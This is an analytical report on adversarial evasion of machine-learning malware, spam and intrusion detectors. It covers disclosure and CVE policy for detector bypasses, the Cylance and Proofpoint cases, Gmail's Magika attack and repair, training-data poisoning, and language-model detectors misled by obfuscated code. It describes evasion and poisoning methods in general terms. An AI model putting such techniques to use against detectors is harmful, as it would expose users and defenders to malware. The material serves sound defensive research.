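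Vendors can fairly object to a full adversarial test before every release, because a team that ships several updates a day cannot give each one to human attackers for a week. But it can automatically replay every known bypass, along with variants, and stop the update if any of them works. Human testers can attack the current version while it is still in the first ring, which would delay the wider release only if they found something worth fixing.

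## Whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability

Anyone who finds a repeatable way past a detector has to decide whether to call it a vulnerability or only a bypass. A vulnerability can receive a CVE identifier, and much of routine patching depends on those identifiers. The vendor may fix a bypass quietly, and customers may never learn that it existed. Specialists disagree about which word fits. In two well-documented cases from 2019, the attack that looked milder received an identifier and the one that looked more serious did not.

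### What an identifier sets in motion

The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, lists only flaws that have a CVE identifier. Government rules tell federal civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean "in the database" (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). An agency therefore doesn't have to patch a flaw without an identifier. Companies work similarly. A scanning tool finds which version of a program each computer runs, looks up that version's identifiers and gives the IT staff a list of things to patch, which leaves out any bypass without an identifier.

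Many of the organisations that issue identifiers are vendors, which assign them to flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require issuing organisations to publish a record within 72 hours of making an identifier public. Vendors must also keep a page of security notices that anyone can read without logging in. They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

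Whether a flaw is called a vulnerability or a bypass also affects how researchers disclose it. Many who would follow coordinated disclosure for a vulnerability feel no obligation to do so for a bypass. EU law has its own definition of a vulnerability and imposes duties based on it.

However, assigning an identifier to a bypass can distract staff from flaws they could patch. Many organisations require their staff to fix every known vulnerability promptly, but the entry for a bypass stays open if the only remedy is to add other layers of defence. Attackers can evade almost any detector somehow, so numbering every evasion could produce a very long list that nobody can clear.

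Both sides can appeal to the definition of a vulnerability as something that lets someone violate a product's "explicit or implicit security policy", because it is unclear what policy a detector has. If a vendor says its product catches 95% of malware, nobody would call each missed file a vulnerability, because the vendor never promised to catch them all. But suppose an attacker can alter the files it does catch so that most get through. One side can argue that this breaks the vendor's promise, and the other that the promise only covered unaltered files.

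### The Cylance bypass

Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought in 2018, sold an antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network. On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a small security firm in Sydney, announced a way to make the network classify known malware as harmless. The network gave too much weight to features that anyone can change without rewriting the program. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, said the analysis, bypass and blog post took about a week altogether, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

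Skylight tested the technique on 384 malicious files, and it worked on more than 83% of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*. In many cases the product's score moved from about −900 (clearly malicious) to about +900 (harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) gives a success rate of "close to 90%" for the same number of files, and 100% for the ten most common malware families of May 2019.

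Cylance's own tests gave a success rate of 50%. With 384 files, chance would move the result by only about four percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the gap. Cylance probably tested different files, applied the technique differently or counted success in another way. The difference hardly affects the risk to customers, because an attacker whose first file fails can try another.

Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing, and people still argue about that choice. Its chief technology officer, Shahar Zini, told SecurityWeek that the firm did not consider its finding a software vulnerability but "rather a bypass, for which disclosure is less common". Skylight left the details needed to repeat the attack out of what it published and gave them to Cylance afterward.

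The vendor first called the finding an "unvalidated potential bypass" and suggested the researchers might have set the product up wrongly. Three days later it confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports the vendor's claim that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Skylight had some evidence against this. It says it ran altered files on machines with the product installed and no other part of the product blocked them, but it does not say how many files it ran this way.

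BlackBerry fixed its cloud scoring at once and promised an update for customers' computers within days. It removed the features most open to tampering, added checks for manipulated features, and changed the model to detect when a few features dominate the score. Its statement called the problem a "vulnerability" throughout, although vendors usually have more reason than researchers to prefer the milder word, "bypass". The stronger word helped BlackBerry because it could fairly point out that responsible researchers report vulnerabilities to the vendor before publishing them. Calling the problem a bypass suited Skylight, which would then have broken no custom by publishing it.

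On 1 August 2019, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published its own account, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, which describes a bypass that even unsophisticated attackers could use, whichever success rate is right. CERT/CC gave the note a number from its own series, VU#489481, but listed no CVE identifier and did not explain why.

In the note, CERT/CC also doubted that the fix would be enough. It expected the update to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it saw the bypass as one instance of a general weakness in machine learning and thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It advised customers to add other layers of detection even after installing the update. CERT/CC based its doubt on the resemblance between Cylance's network and networks that researchers had deceived in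 face recognition and self-driving cars. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make deception harder. The doubt was reasonable, but CERT/CC had not tested the repaired product.

Ashkenazy expected a real repair to take much longer than three days. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block the specific technique, but that attackers would easily get around the block. Removing the bias would mean choosing features differently, retraining the model and checking it thoroughly. BlackBerry's description of its fix includes some of this work, but outsiders could not easily judge how much.

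The vendor told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the problem. On 7 September, seven weeks after its first announcement, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and published the details it had withheld. The vendor had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check this. A CVE record would have listed the affected products and versions in one place, where home users or their advisers could have looked theirs up. It would not have forced the vendor to fix the home edition sooner, although a public entry marked as unfixed puts some pressure on a vendor.

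AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, eventually listed the bypass as AVID-2023-V004. The identifier helps researchers refer to the case, but the federal patching rules described above depend on CVE identifiers.

### A spam score that received an identifier

Researchers presented the second attack at a security conference in September 2019. Proofpoint's email filter wrote spam scores into message headers, the technical lines most readers never see. An outsider who collected enough scores could train a copy of the scoring model and study it to learn how to write emails that the original would score more favourably. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs much of the CVE system, gave this attack the identifier CVE-2019-20634 and published the record on 30 March 2020.

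Proofpoint disputed how much the finding mattered. The copied model only detected spam, not viruses or other malware. The score in the headers was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block messages. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusts its scoring for each recipient in real time, and Proofpoint said this engine could not be copied in the same way. The attack also assumed that a customer's other mail servers sent bounce messages for nonexistent addresses, which Proofpoint already advised customers to prevent.

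These are good reasons to think the attack would seldom deliver much malicious email. They are weaker reasons against assigning an identifier, because Proofpoint also acknowledged that every version of the product was affected. Its notice gave customers two useful remedies, which were to reject mail for non-existent recipients and, optionally, to stop adding the scores to messages.

The assessors scored the attack 3.7 out of 10 in the record, which counts as low. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easy an attack is with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The assessors recorded a low effect on confidentiality and none on the other two. The score therefore reflects a small leak of information about the model but does not account for malicious emails getting through, although the written description names this as the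 attacker's goal. If the assessors had also recorded a low effect on integrity, the score would have been 4.8, which counts as medium.

| | Cylance | Proofpoint |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector classified | Programs | Email, as spam or not |
| Published effect | Most malicious files tested passed as harmless | Outsiders could copy the scoring model and craft better-scoring emails |
| Vendor's position | A vulnerability affecting one component, now fixed | Low severity, and dependent on several assumptions |
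| Action for customers | Mostly none, because the update was automatic | Change two settings |
| CVE identifier | None | CVE-2019-20634 |

The different outcomes do not prove that anyone applied a consistent distinction. No public document explains why the Proofpoint case received an identifier and the Cylance case did not, and perhaps nobody requested one for Cylance. The rules also changed between the two cases. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, version 2.0 took effect in January 2018 and version 3.0 on 5 March 2020, less than four weeks before MITRE published the Proofpoint record.

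### Is the flaw in the product or the method?

In March 2020, eleven days before the Proofpoint record appeared, CERT/CC published note VU#425163, which recommended adversarial training and layered defence. CERT/CC used the word "vulnerability" far more broadly there than it was used in either product case. It argued that misclassification is a flaw in gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors.

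The formal statement is short. Let *x* be the features of an input, *f* the trained network and *y* the label it gives to *x*. An attacker can then find other features *x*′ such that

|*x* − *x*′| < ε and *f*(*x*′) = *y*′,

where ε is a small number and *y*′ is a different label of the attacker's choosing. On this account, the Cylance bypass is one example of a problem that every such network has. CERT/CC named no vendors, partly because vendors seldom disclose how they train their models, and it knew of no specific practical solution.

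Applying this to detectors has three problems. First, ε cannot be arbitrarily small. A network's score changes continuously with its input, so a small enough change will not reverse a clear verdict, and someone has to measure how large a change is needed. Second, the statement concerns features, while an attacker needs a working program or a readable email that has those features. Third, attackers also evade models trained in other ways. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues defeated in 2004 calculated its weights by counting words, without gradient descent. The note is right that the weakness is general, but blaming it on one training method seems wrong.

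Spring and colleagues tried to decide whether such a flaw should have a CVE identifier. Three of the four had helped to write the note, so they had an unusual interest in the answer. They distinguish four levels at which a product can be vulnerable. The detector examples in this table fit these levels only roughly, because one attack can involve several levels.

| Level | Ordinary example | Detector example | Who can fix it |
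|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | An administrator lets every user change a system folder | A mail system sends bounce messages that expose spam scores | The customer |
| Implementation | Versions 3.2.9 and earlier of a program contain a bug | Cylance's model gave too much weight to easily altered features | The vendor |
| Protocol | The Bluetooth standard contains a flaw | None in these cases | The standards body, then every vendor |
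| Algorithm | Two files can be made to share one MD5 fingerprint | Networks trained by gradient descent can be made to misclassify | Nobody yet |

Most CVE identifiers belong to the implementation level, where a vendor can name the faulty versions and release a fixed one. A flaw at a higher level affects everything built on that level. There is a precedent for giving such flaws identifiers, since MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, has one.

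Spring and colleagues then went through the 2020 CVE rules. The first counted anything as a vulnerability if the product's owner called it one, but gradient descent has no owner. The second covered violations of a security policy. The researchers suggested that a detector's policy could be a maximum acceptable rate of false negatives, which an attacker would violate by pushing the rate higher. A third allowed an identifier for anything with a negative impact, which some systems would surely suffer. Another required a single identifier, shared by all affected products, when there is no secure way to use a specification. They concluded that VU#425163 deserved an identifier under a literal reading of the rules.

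Several of the analysts, and of their colleagues at CERT/CC, were still reluctant to number the flaw as a vulnerability. They thought it might belong in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake, which already had an entry for systems that handle adversarial input badly. A CWE entry does not require customers to patch anything. The analysts gave three reasons: the algorithm has no owner, some models never receive input from an attacker, and many organisations must fix numbered vulnerabilities promptly, but the only known remedy here is defence in depth. The first and third reasons apply to detectors, but the second does not, because detectors receive hostile input all the time.

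CVSS severity scoring was also a poor fit. It tells assessors to assume the reasonable worst case. For an algorithm that might steer a car, the researchers arrived at the maximum score of 10.0, even with no effect on confidentiality. The attack on one particular learned model, Proofpoint's, scored 3.7. The researchers thought 10.0 was probably unreasonable and suspected the fault lay with CVSS. A hospital cannot use a score assigned to an algorithm to judge whether its own malware detector needs urgent attention.

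### Numbering models instead

The paper's second thought experiment gave identifiers to trained models. A model has a version, can stay in use for years and often has an owner, so it resembles an ordinary product more closely than an algorithm does. Apple set a possible precedent in 2019 when it improved Face ID's machine learning models to fix a flaw that had an identifier.

The researchers imagined a vulnerability identifier for two image-recognition models that failed to detect a person wearing a T-shirt with a specially designed pattern. Its record could include much more specific advice than a warning about gradient descent. For example, it could recommend infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed shirt. For a malware detector, the advice might be to install a particular version or turn on a second scanner for one type of file.

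Assigning vulnerability identifiers to models would be difficult in practice. Vendors rarely disclose which models their products contain, so scanning tools could not easily find the affected computers. Researchers might stop sharing models if they thought an identifier would reflect badly on them. Academic researchers often publish attacks without warning anyone, which would conflict with coordinated disclosure. An attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any model known at the time, so every released system would have at least one open identifier. The researchers saw some value in this because it would make the risk plain to buyers, but buyers seem more likely to learn to ignore a warning that appears on every product.

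They estimated that numbering models would add at most several hundred identifiers a year, when the CVE Program was already issuing about 20,000. That would be manageable if each model received one entry, but detectors might produce more because vendors update them often. The 2020 rules set no minimum lifetime for a numbered product, but a record that names a model version is of little use if the vendor replaces that version within hours. For fast-changing products, a record would have to describe the bypass technique and give the date from which the product resists it.

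The paper makes no final recommendation. Its authors left open whether the rules or analysts' intuitions should change. In the end the rules changed.

### The rule since August 2026

Rule 4.1.6 of the current numbering rules took effect on 25 August 2026. It covers attempts to get past "inherently imperfect detection", as well as techniques that make flaws harder to exploit. An authority should normally not treat the ability to bypass them as a vulnerability. The rule gives two examples of exceptions:

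- The technique is "fundamentally ineffective".
- The implementation of the technique contains a specific vulnerability.

This rule leaves room for judgement because it uses "should not", which the CVE Program reserves for recommendations, rather than "must not", which marks a prohibition. The exceptions are only examples, so an authority may recognise others. Another rule forbids authorities to decide based on the type of technology alone, so they cannot refuse an identifier merely because a product uses machine learning.

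The previous version of the rule, in the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, took effect in May 2025 and had a different exception. A bypass could count if a product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and failed to do so. The result therefore depended partly on marketing. A bypass was more likely to count if the vendor had promised to catch one named family of malware than if it had promised "next-generation protection". The new exceptions improve on this because they depend on how the detector works, but outsiders may be unable to make the technical judgements they require.

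The rule does not make clear whether the Cylance bypass should receive an identifier. The general principle counts against one, since every malware detector is imperfect. The first exception probably does not apply, because the product caught a good deal of ordinary malware, though it may have been close to ineffective against anyone who knew the technique. The rule sets no evasion rate at which an imperfect product becomes ineffective and does not specify whether to measure that rate against ordinary or adaptive attackers.

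The second exception fits better, because Cylance's model had an identifiable fault and the vendor made specific changes to correct it. But the exception applies only if the implementation contains a vulnerability, which is the original question. If the file parser had crashed on a malformed file and let it through, everyone would agree that was a vulnerability. A poor set of learned weights is harder to classify. CERT/CC could reasonably call it another case of a general weakness, and BlackBerry's engineers could reasonably call it a fault they had found and removed.

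Under a separate rule that might settle the matter, authorities should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability. The 2020 version required them to agree. BlackBerry repeatedly called the Cylance bypass a vulnerability, so the bypass would have a good claim to an identifier under today's rules. Both versions give vendors an awkward incentive to call a fault a "detection gap" instead of a "vulnerability", since doing so may avoid a public record.

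The vendor also often makes the first decision, because many vendors assign identifiers for their own products. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide. A researcher who has not made the flaw public must use the dispute procedure if the vendor decides it is not a vulnerability. In both cases, if the deciding authority cannot reach a clear decision after a fair effort, it should assign the identifier. This instruction would favour the researcher in a hard case, which conflicts with rule 4.1.6, under which the vendor would be favoured.

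Proofpoint's case is easier. Its record keeps its identifier regardless of the new rule, because changes do not apply to existing records. A similar report today would probably qualify as well. The product disclosed scores that let outsiders copy the model, and customers could stop the disclosure by changing a setting. An authority could treat this as an information leak without deciding whether a failure to detect is a vulnerability. However, the scores may not have been meant to be secret, since Proofpoint included them to show customers how it had judged a message. If they were not, the report would describe only a way of writing emails that score better, which looks like an ordinary bypass.

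Whether VU#425163 counts as a vulnerability would depend on the meaning of "fundamentally ineffective". Anyone who accepts CERT/CC's view that attackers can always fool such networks, given enough effort, might apply the phrase to all of them. The exception would then cover every such network, leaving nothing under the general rule. It makes more sense to keep the phrase for methods that give almost no protection even against moderate effort, and to leave the general weakness in the CWE catalogue.

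Products without machine learning raise the same problem. *CVE-2025-1716* (2025), published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, describes a scanner that checks AI model files against a list of dangerous commands. The list omitted one, so a malicious file could pass as safe. The record lists this omission as a vulnerability in every version up to 0.0.20. An antivirus company that lacks a signature for a new virus has a similar omission, but it is not generally expected to publish a CVE record. The difference seems to be that the scanner's omission let through a whole class of files and that one new version fixed it.

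That difference suggests a workable test, under which an authority would assign an identifier when a technique works on many inputs and the vendor or customer can take a specific step to stop it. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases would both qualify, but a single disguised file would not, nor would the general fact that neural networks make mistakes. The test works less well for partial fixes. If a vendor blocks the published technique but a close variant still works, the rules allow the authority either to reuse the old identifier or to assign a new one. With detectors, this could happen repeatedly.

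### How many records involve attacks on AI?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records published from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 records, or 1.57%, were related to AI. About 1,340 of these described conventional flaws in the software and components used to build AI systems. The other 670 or so, 0.52% of all the records, involved attacks on the AI itself. Records of this kind became more common from 2024.

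The smaller figures are sensitive to sorting errors. If the system had misplaced just 0.5% of the unrelated records in the group of attacks on AI, it would have added about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole group. The group also covers every kind of AI product, so detector bypasses can make up only part of it. The low count is a poor measure of how often people find such bypasses, because a bypass that never receives an identifier cannot appear in the data. Maugeri likewise concludes that current disclosure practice captures only part of the threat, and recommends keeping more detailed records and using sources beyond the CVE list.

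According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the CVE Program's AI working group presented a draft playbook in October 2025 to clarify when a flaw in an AI system should receive a CVE identifier. The draft concentrated on issues such as model files that run hidden code when opened, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The group thought that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves. Board members wanted precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

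The group's emphasis is sensible for a chatbot connected to a company's files, where the developer can restrict what the model can reach through the application. It is less helpful for a malware detector, whose main function is to deliver the model's verdict. In the Cylance case, the flaw was in the model itself.

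## What adversarial tests have found and what could be repaired

Gmail's malware detection relies partly on a machine learning model that identifies an attachment's file type, such as PDF or spreadsheet, so that Gmail can send the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. The model doesn't decide whether the file is malicious, but *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could get malware delivered by fooling it. Most published tests attack a model in a laboratory, but this team, from Google and Google DeepMind, attacked a system that was protecting real users and then helped to repair it.

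### How a file-type error let malware through Gmail

Running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail works in three stages. A fast signature scan looks for known malware. If it finds nothing, a router identifies the file's type and sends the file to one or more specialised scanners for detailed examination. An attacker can avoid the PDF scanner by making the router mistake a PDF for a Windows program, which is much easier than fooling the scanner itself.

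The router includes Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and estimates how likely each of 113 file types is. Google reported that Magika identified types more accurately than its older rules, which let it send 11% more files to specialised scanners. Magika's developers had said they did not design it to withstand attack, but Gmail adopted it because it was more accurate on many important file types.

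Gmail was using the same learned parameters as the version of Magika that Google had published, so the researchers could plan a white-box attack on their own computers. They tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. When they could change any byte, five changes were enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. Some of those changes would have stopped a file from opening, so the researchers next took seven common formats and changed only bytes that do not affect how the file works. They then needed 13 changes to reach 90%, and with more they reached 100%.

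These percentages measure how often the researchers fooled Magika, not how often malware got through Gmail. To test the whole system, they sent a malicious PDF to their own account, with Gmail's permission, and Gmail delivered it. Besides fooling Magika, this required picking a PDF that popular antivirus products already missed, sending it without its usual file extension and deceiving Gmail's older file-type checks. Many recipients would have trouble opening a file with no extension, although this one opened normally on a version of Linux. The test proves the attack was possible, but one file cannot show how often it would have worked.

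The researchers then tried several repairs. The simplest was to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new parameters private. An attacker with one substitute model then succeeded much less often, but an attacker who trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them regained most of the lost success rate. Changing the network's design or which bytes it reads also made attacks more expensive, but did not stop a well-funded attacker.

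The best defence scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model processes them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. A network trained on these lightly scrambled bytes can still learn to recognise file types, but an attacker without the key cannot easily work out which changes to the original file will alter the result. More rounds made the model much less accurate. One round added less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed this version.

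| Version of Magika | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The model itself, and freedom to change any byte | 5 | 90% |
| Public | The model itself, but the file must keep working | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained in private | One substitute model | 10 | 35% |
| Scrambled input with a secret key | 512 substitute models | 50 | 20% |

The fall from 90% to 20% reflects two changes, because the attacker in the last row faces the scrambling and also has no access to the model. Nasr and colleagues accept that someone with access to the deployed model, or with a large budget for trial and error, could still evade it. They wanted to make the router hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

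This case is good evidence for testing before release. The attack was mostly a known method applied to a public model, so a competent test would probably have found the weakness before Gmail adopted Magika, and the repair required few resources. Supporters of early release can reply that Gmail's users benefited from more accurate scanning in the meantime.

### A vendor attacks its own kind of model

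The antivirus company Kaspersky published a similar exercise, *How to confuse antimalware neural networks*. Its staff built a network resembling one in the company's products and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, the network caught about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

Kaspersky then used full knowledge of the network to evade it with about 89% of the malware it had caught. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the network would catch about 600 in their original form but only about 66 after the changes. Kaspersky also looked for a single addition that would disguise any file, because an attacker could reuse it without any expertise. It tried an average of the additions that had worked, which succeeded on only 17% of files. This is reassuring, since the Cylance bypass was dangerous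 largely because one technique worked on so many files.

Hiding the model from the attacker made little difference. In a second experiment, the attacker knew how the product computed its features and could use the product to scan files, but did not have the model. Kaspersky trained substitute models with different designs on different files, and attacks planned using these substitutes worked about as well on the original network. Some worked better, though they took more steps.

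Kaspersky had less success with repairs. Training a second network on the first one's scores did not help, and neither did adding random noise during training. A third method ran the network several times with random parts switched off and flagged files whose scores varied unusually. It caught half of the altered malware but also flagged about 10% of the unaltered malware. Kaspersky does not give the most important figure, which is how many harmless files the method flagged. If it flagged them at the same rate, it would produce 10,000 times as many false alarms as the company's limit allows.

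The fourth idea was a *monotonic* network, in which adding content to a file can raise its score but never lower it. This would defeat any attack that only adds content. However, such a network can never treat any content, such as strings typical of ordinary software, as a sign that a file is harmless. Kaspersky described this design but reported no results for it.

The 89% figure needs two qualifications. Kaspersky changed the numbers that describe each file, within limits meant to reflect what someone could do to a real program, but reported no check that the altered programs still ran. It also attacked one model on its own. The company says its products combine several models with rules, behaviour monitoring and human analysts, so fooling one model would not by itself cause a missed attack. This is plausible, but Kaspersky did not publish a test of the full product against the altered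 files. It still told customers more than most vendors do, including which defences had failed.

### Malware studies since 2018

Academic researchers have run many tests of this kind. In 2018 Fleshman and colleagues concluded that detectors based purely on machine learning could withstand modified malware better than conventional antivirus products. In 2019 Sharif, Lucas and colleagues replaced some of a program's instructions with equivalent ones, keeping only the replacements that made the target network more likely to misclassify the program. Kaspersky summarises this method and another by Demetrio and colleagues, who added content from harmless programs to malware. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful attempts, and penalised attempts that added too much.

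*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that, in a test of 200 files, this last method reduced the average number of VirusTotal products that flagged a file from about 47 to about 35. It also collects the rates that other researchers claimed for their own methods. Most of these researchers attacked EMBER, a public detector released in 2018 that preceded Joyce and colleagues' EMBER2024 model.

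| Method | Evasion of public detectors | Evasion of commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| *MAB-Malware* | 74–97% | 32–48% |
| AMG | 54% on EMBER | 2% on average |
| MalwareTotal | 99% on EMBER | 93% and 99% on two products |

The rates are not directly comparable because the researchers used different files, products and time limits. AMG, in the middle row, learns by trial and error which changes work against EMBER. This made it less effective against commercial products than choosing changes at random, which evaded them about 12% of the time. An attack tuned to one detector can therefore be of little use against others.

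Košťál and Jureček then ran five such tools to build a public dataset of altered malware. One part contains 44,347 files grouped by malware family, and the other 33,596 files grouped by type, such as spyware. Of the files that EMBER had detected before alteration, 98.35% of those in the first part and 92.20% of those in the second evaded it afterward.

These rates are weak evidence about current products. EMBER had caught only 42% of the first group before anyone altered the files. The researchers also ran the tools in six configurations and kept the best result for each file, so the rates apply to an attacker who gets several attempts. They did not check that the altered files still worked. Tools aimed at EMBER2024, which caught almost 98% of the unaltered files, had a relatively low success rate. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they examined on VirusTotal also resisted the altered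 files well, though some other products there did badly.

These results suggest that a high evasion rate against a well-known public model is mainly a warning about old models and weaker products, at least when the attacker uses ready-made tools. The earlier studies had made it look like a warning about the whole industry. The results are weaker evidence about a skilled attacker who studies one product, because none of these tools worked that way.

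### When missed malware becomes training data

Altered malware that escapes detection can end up in the next model's training data labelled as harmless. Košťál and Jureček simulated this by training 99 models on each of their two datasets. They varied how much altered malware they added to the training data and how much of it carried the wrong label. On the data grouped by family, a model trained normally passed 26.1% of the altered files in a separate test set. When mislabelled altered files made up just 0.5% of the training data, the retrained model passed 92.8%. (These rates count every altered file the model passed, including any whose original it would have missed too.)

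On unaltered files, the model scored 0.996 both before and after the poisoning on a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A vendor that tested only on ordinary malware would have missed the problem and released the poisoned model with confidence.

The effect reversed when at most a tenth of the added files carried the wrong label. The retrained models then generally caught more altered malware than the original model did, but they caught less when a fifth or more of the labels were wrong. On the data grouped by type, the models tolerated a slightly larger share of wrong labels. Checking the labels on suspicious files could therefore help more than collecting additional files.

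The jump from 26% to 93% probably overstates the danger to a commercial vendor. The family dataset contains many similar files, and a model trained on it caught only 28% of the malware in the other dataset, so it was already a poor detector. The poisoning and test files also came from the same tools, and the model may have learned to treat traces of those tools as a sign of harmless software. In a training set as large as the one Joyce and colleagues used, 0.5% would be about 13,000 files, all of which an attacker would have to get past the labelling system.

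### Network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector usually classifies *flows*, which are summaries of individual connections. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compared 15 models on flows covering 20 kinds of attack. It altered malicious flows with eight methods, all aimed at one neural network, then tested them on every model. With these altered flows in the test set, the average share of attacks detected fell from 87% to 67%. The three methods that transferred best to other models had median success rates of 82–88%.

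Alatawi combined the models that performed best on ordinary traffic by having them vote, but one of the eight attack methods still succeeded 98% of the time.

As with programs, though, altering a list of features is easier than altering the network traffic it describes. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) notes that success rates measured on features systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve in practice. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) acknowledges that all the altered samples its attacks produce would be broken packets. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) treats such evasions as weaknesses in the model, not as proof that anyone could generate the traffic.

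This objection does not apply to Nassiri's poisoning experiments. The models in these experiments classify a new flow using labelled examples supplied with it. The attacker only influences which examples the model receives, and all of them are real, unmodified flows.

### Detectors built on language models

Some newer detectors use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read a program's code and judge its purpose, which should in principle make superficial changes less effective. *Digital Camouflage* (Böke, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on malware whose code had been rearranged by a compiler, the software that turns source code into a program. The rearranged code was harder to follow but still malicious, and it easily misled all three models. Their developers have since released stronger models, so the result may not apply to detectors built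 today.

Microsoft's Project Ire is an *agent*, a system that chooses its own steps. It uses language models and the tools of human analysts to investigate a file before judging whether it is malicious. Microsoft reported two tests of Ire in 2025. In one, on public collections of Windows drivers (small programs that control hardware), 98% of the files Ire flagged were malicious (its *precision*), and it flagged 83% of the malicious files (its *recall*), according to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*.

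The second test used about 4,000 "hard target" files that were waiting for human experts. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that precision fell only to 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26. With a false positive rate of 4%, these figures imply that about 2,200 of the files were malicious. Ire would have flagged roughly 580 of them, along with about 70 harmless files, and missed more than 1,600.

Precision and recall are easy to confuse. SecurityWeek wrote that Ire correctly flagged nine out of ten malicious files in this test, but nine out of ten is the precision, the share of flagged files that were malicious. SecurityWeek reported later in the same article that Ire detected only about a quarter of the malware.

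Neither test was adversarial, since nobody had altered the files to defeat Ire. The fall in recall shows how much results depend on the choice of files. The files behind the lower figure were ones that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*, so the result does not mean that Ire would miss three-quarters of all malware. Catching a quarter of these files without human help could save analysts a lot of work. But a buyer who saw only the recall of 0.83 would expect far too much from a tool meant to handle the difficult cases. Microsoft called the performance moderate and planned to use Ire within Defender, its own security product.

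### Adversarial training and its costs

The most common attempt at a general repair is adversarial training. In symbols, developers look for model parameters *w* that achieve

min over *w* of the average of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; *w*), *y*) ].

Here *x* is a training example, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* a penalty for wrong answers. *S* is the set of changes the developers allow, and δ is one such change. The inner step finds the change that raises the penalty most, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. Developers repeat both steps many times.

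The first drawback is that training takes more computation, about eleven times as much as usual if the inner step needs ten rounds of calculation to find a damaging change. A vendor that retrains every few months can probably manage this, but one that retrains daily on billions of files may not be able to.

The model may also become less accurate on ordinary inputs. When Nasr and colleagues trained Magika against changes of up to 10 bytes, its accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97%, which tripled the number of errors from 10,000 to 30,000 in every million files. Training against 15 bytes pushed accuracy below 90%.

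The greatest weakness is the choice of *S*. When an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, nearly every attack on Magika succeeded again. The researchers abandoned adversarial training for Gmail after these results, partly because an attacker could also train substitute models the same way.

Alatawi found similarly uneven results in network detectors. Adversarial training reduced the average success rate of eight attack methods from 56% to 25% (the paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 41%). Two methods fell to 5% or less, but two others still succeeded 44% and 39% of the time. The second of these succeeded only 9% of the time against a simple vote among models without adversarial training. Combining many adversarially trained models reduced the success rate of seven methods to zero and of the eighth to 27%. However, Alatawi trained and tested these models on the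 same eight methods, so the result does not show how well they would resist other attacks.

Kaspersky says that adversarial examples are harder to fix than ordinary bugs and that no universal protection exists. The published results support this, but they also show that partial repairs can be worthwhile. Adversarial training works best when developers can list most of the changes an attacker can make, and helps much less when the attacker can keep inventing new ones, as is usually the case with software.

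### What routine product tests measure

Buyers are more likely to see results from routine product tests than from this research. AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria regularly test antivirus products against recent malware and malicious websites, count false alarms, and measure how much each product slows the computer. Its makers will have disguised some of this malware to evade antivirus products in general. But in their main tests, the laboratories do not study each product and alter the malware until it gets through. AV-Comparatives has a separate test of targeted attacks that includes evasion techniques, but it also runs the same set of scenarios against every product.

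Products that score well in such tests may still be better at resisting evasion. Košťál and Jureček chose ten leading products that AV-TEST had rated highly in February 2026, and most of these withstood the altered malware better than the products on VirusTotal did as a whole. This may be because good vendors tend to do many things well, rather than because the AV-TEST score measures robustness.

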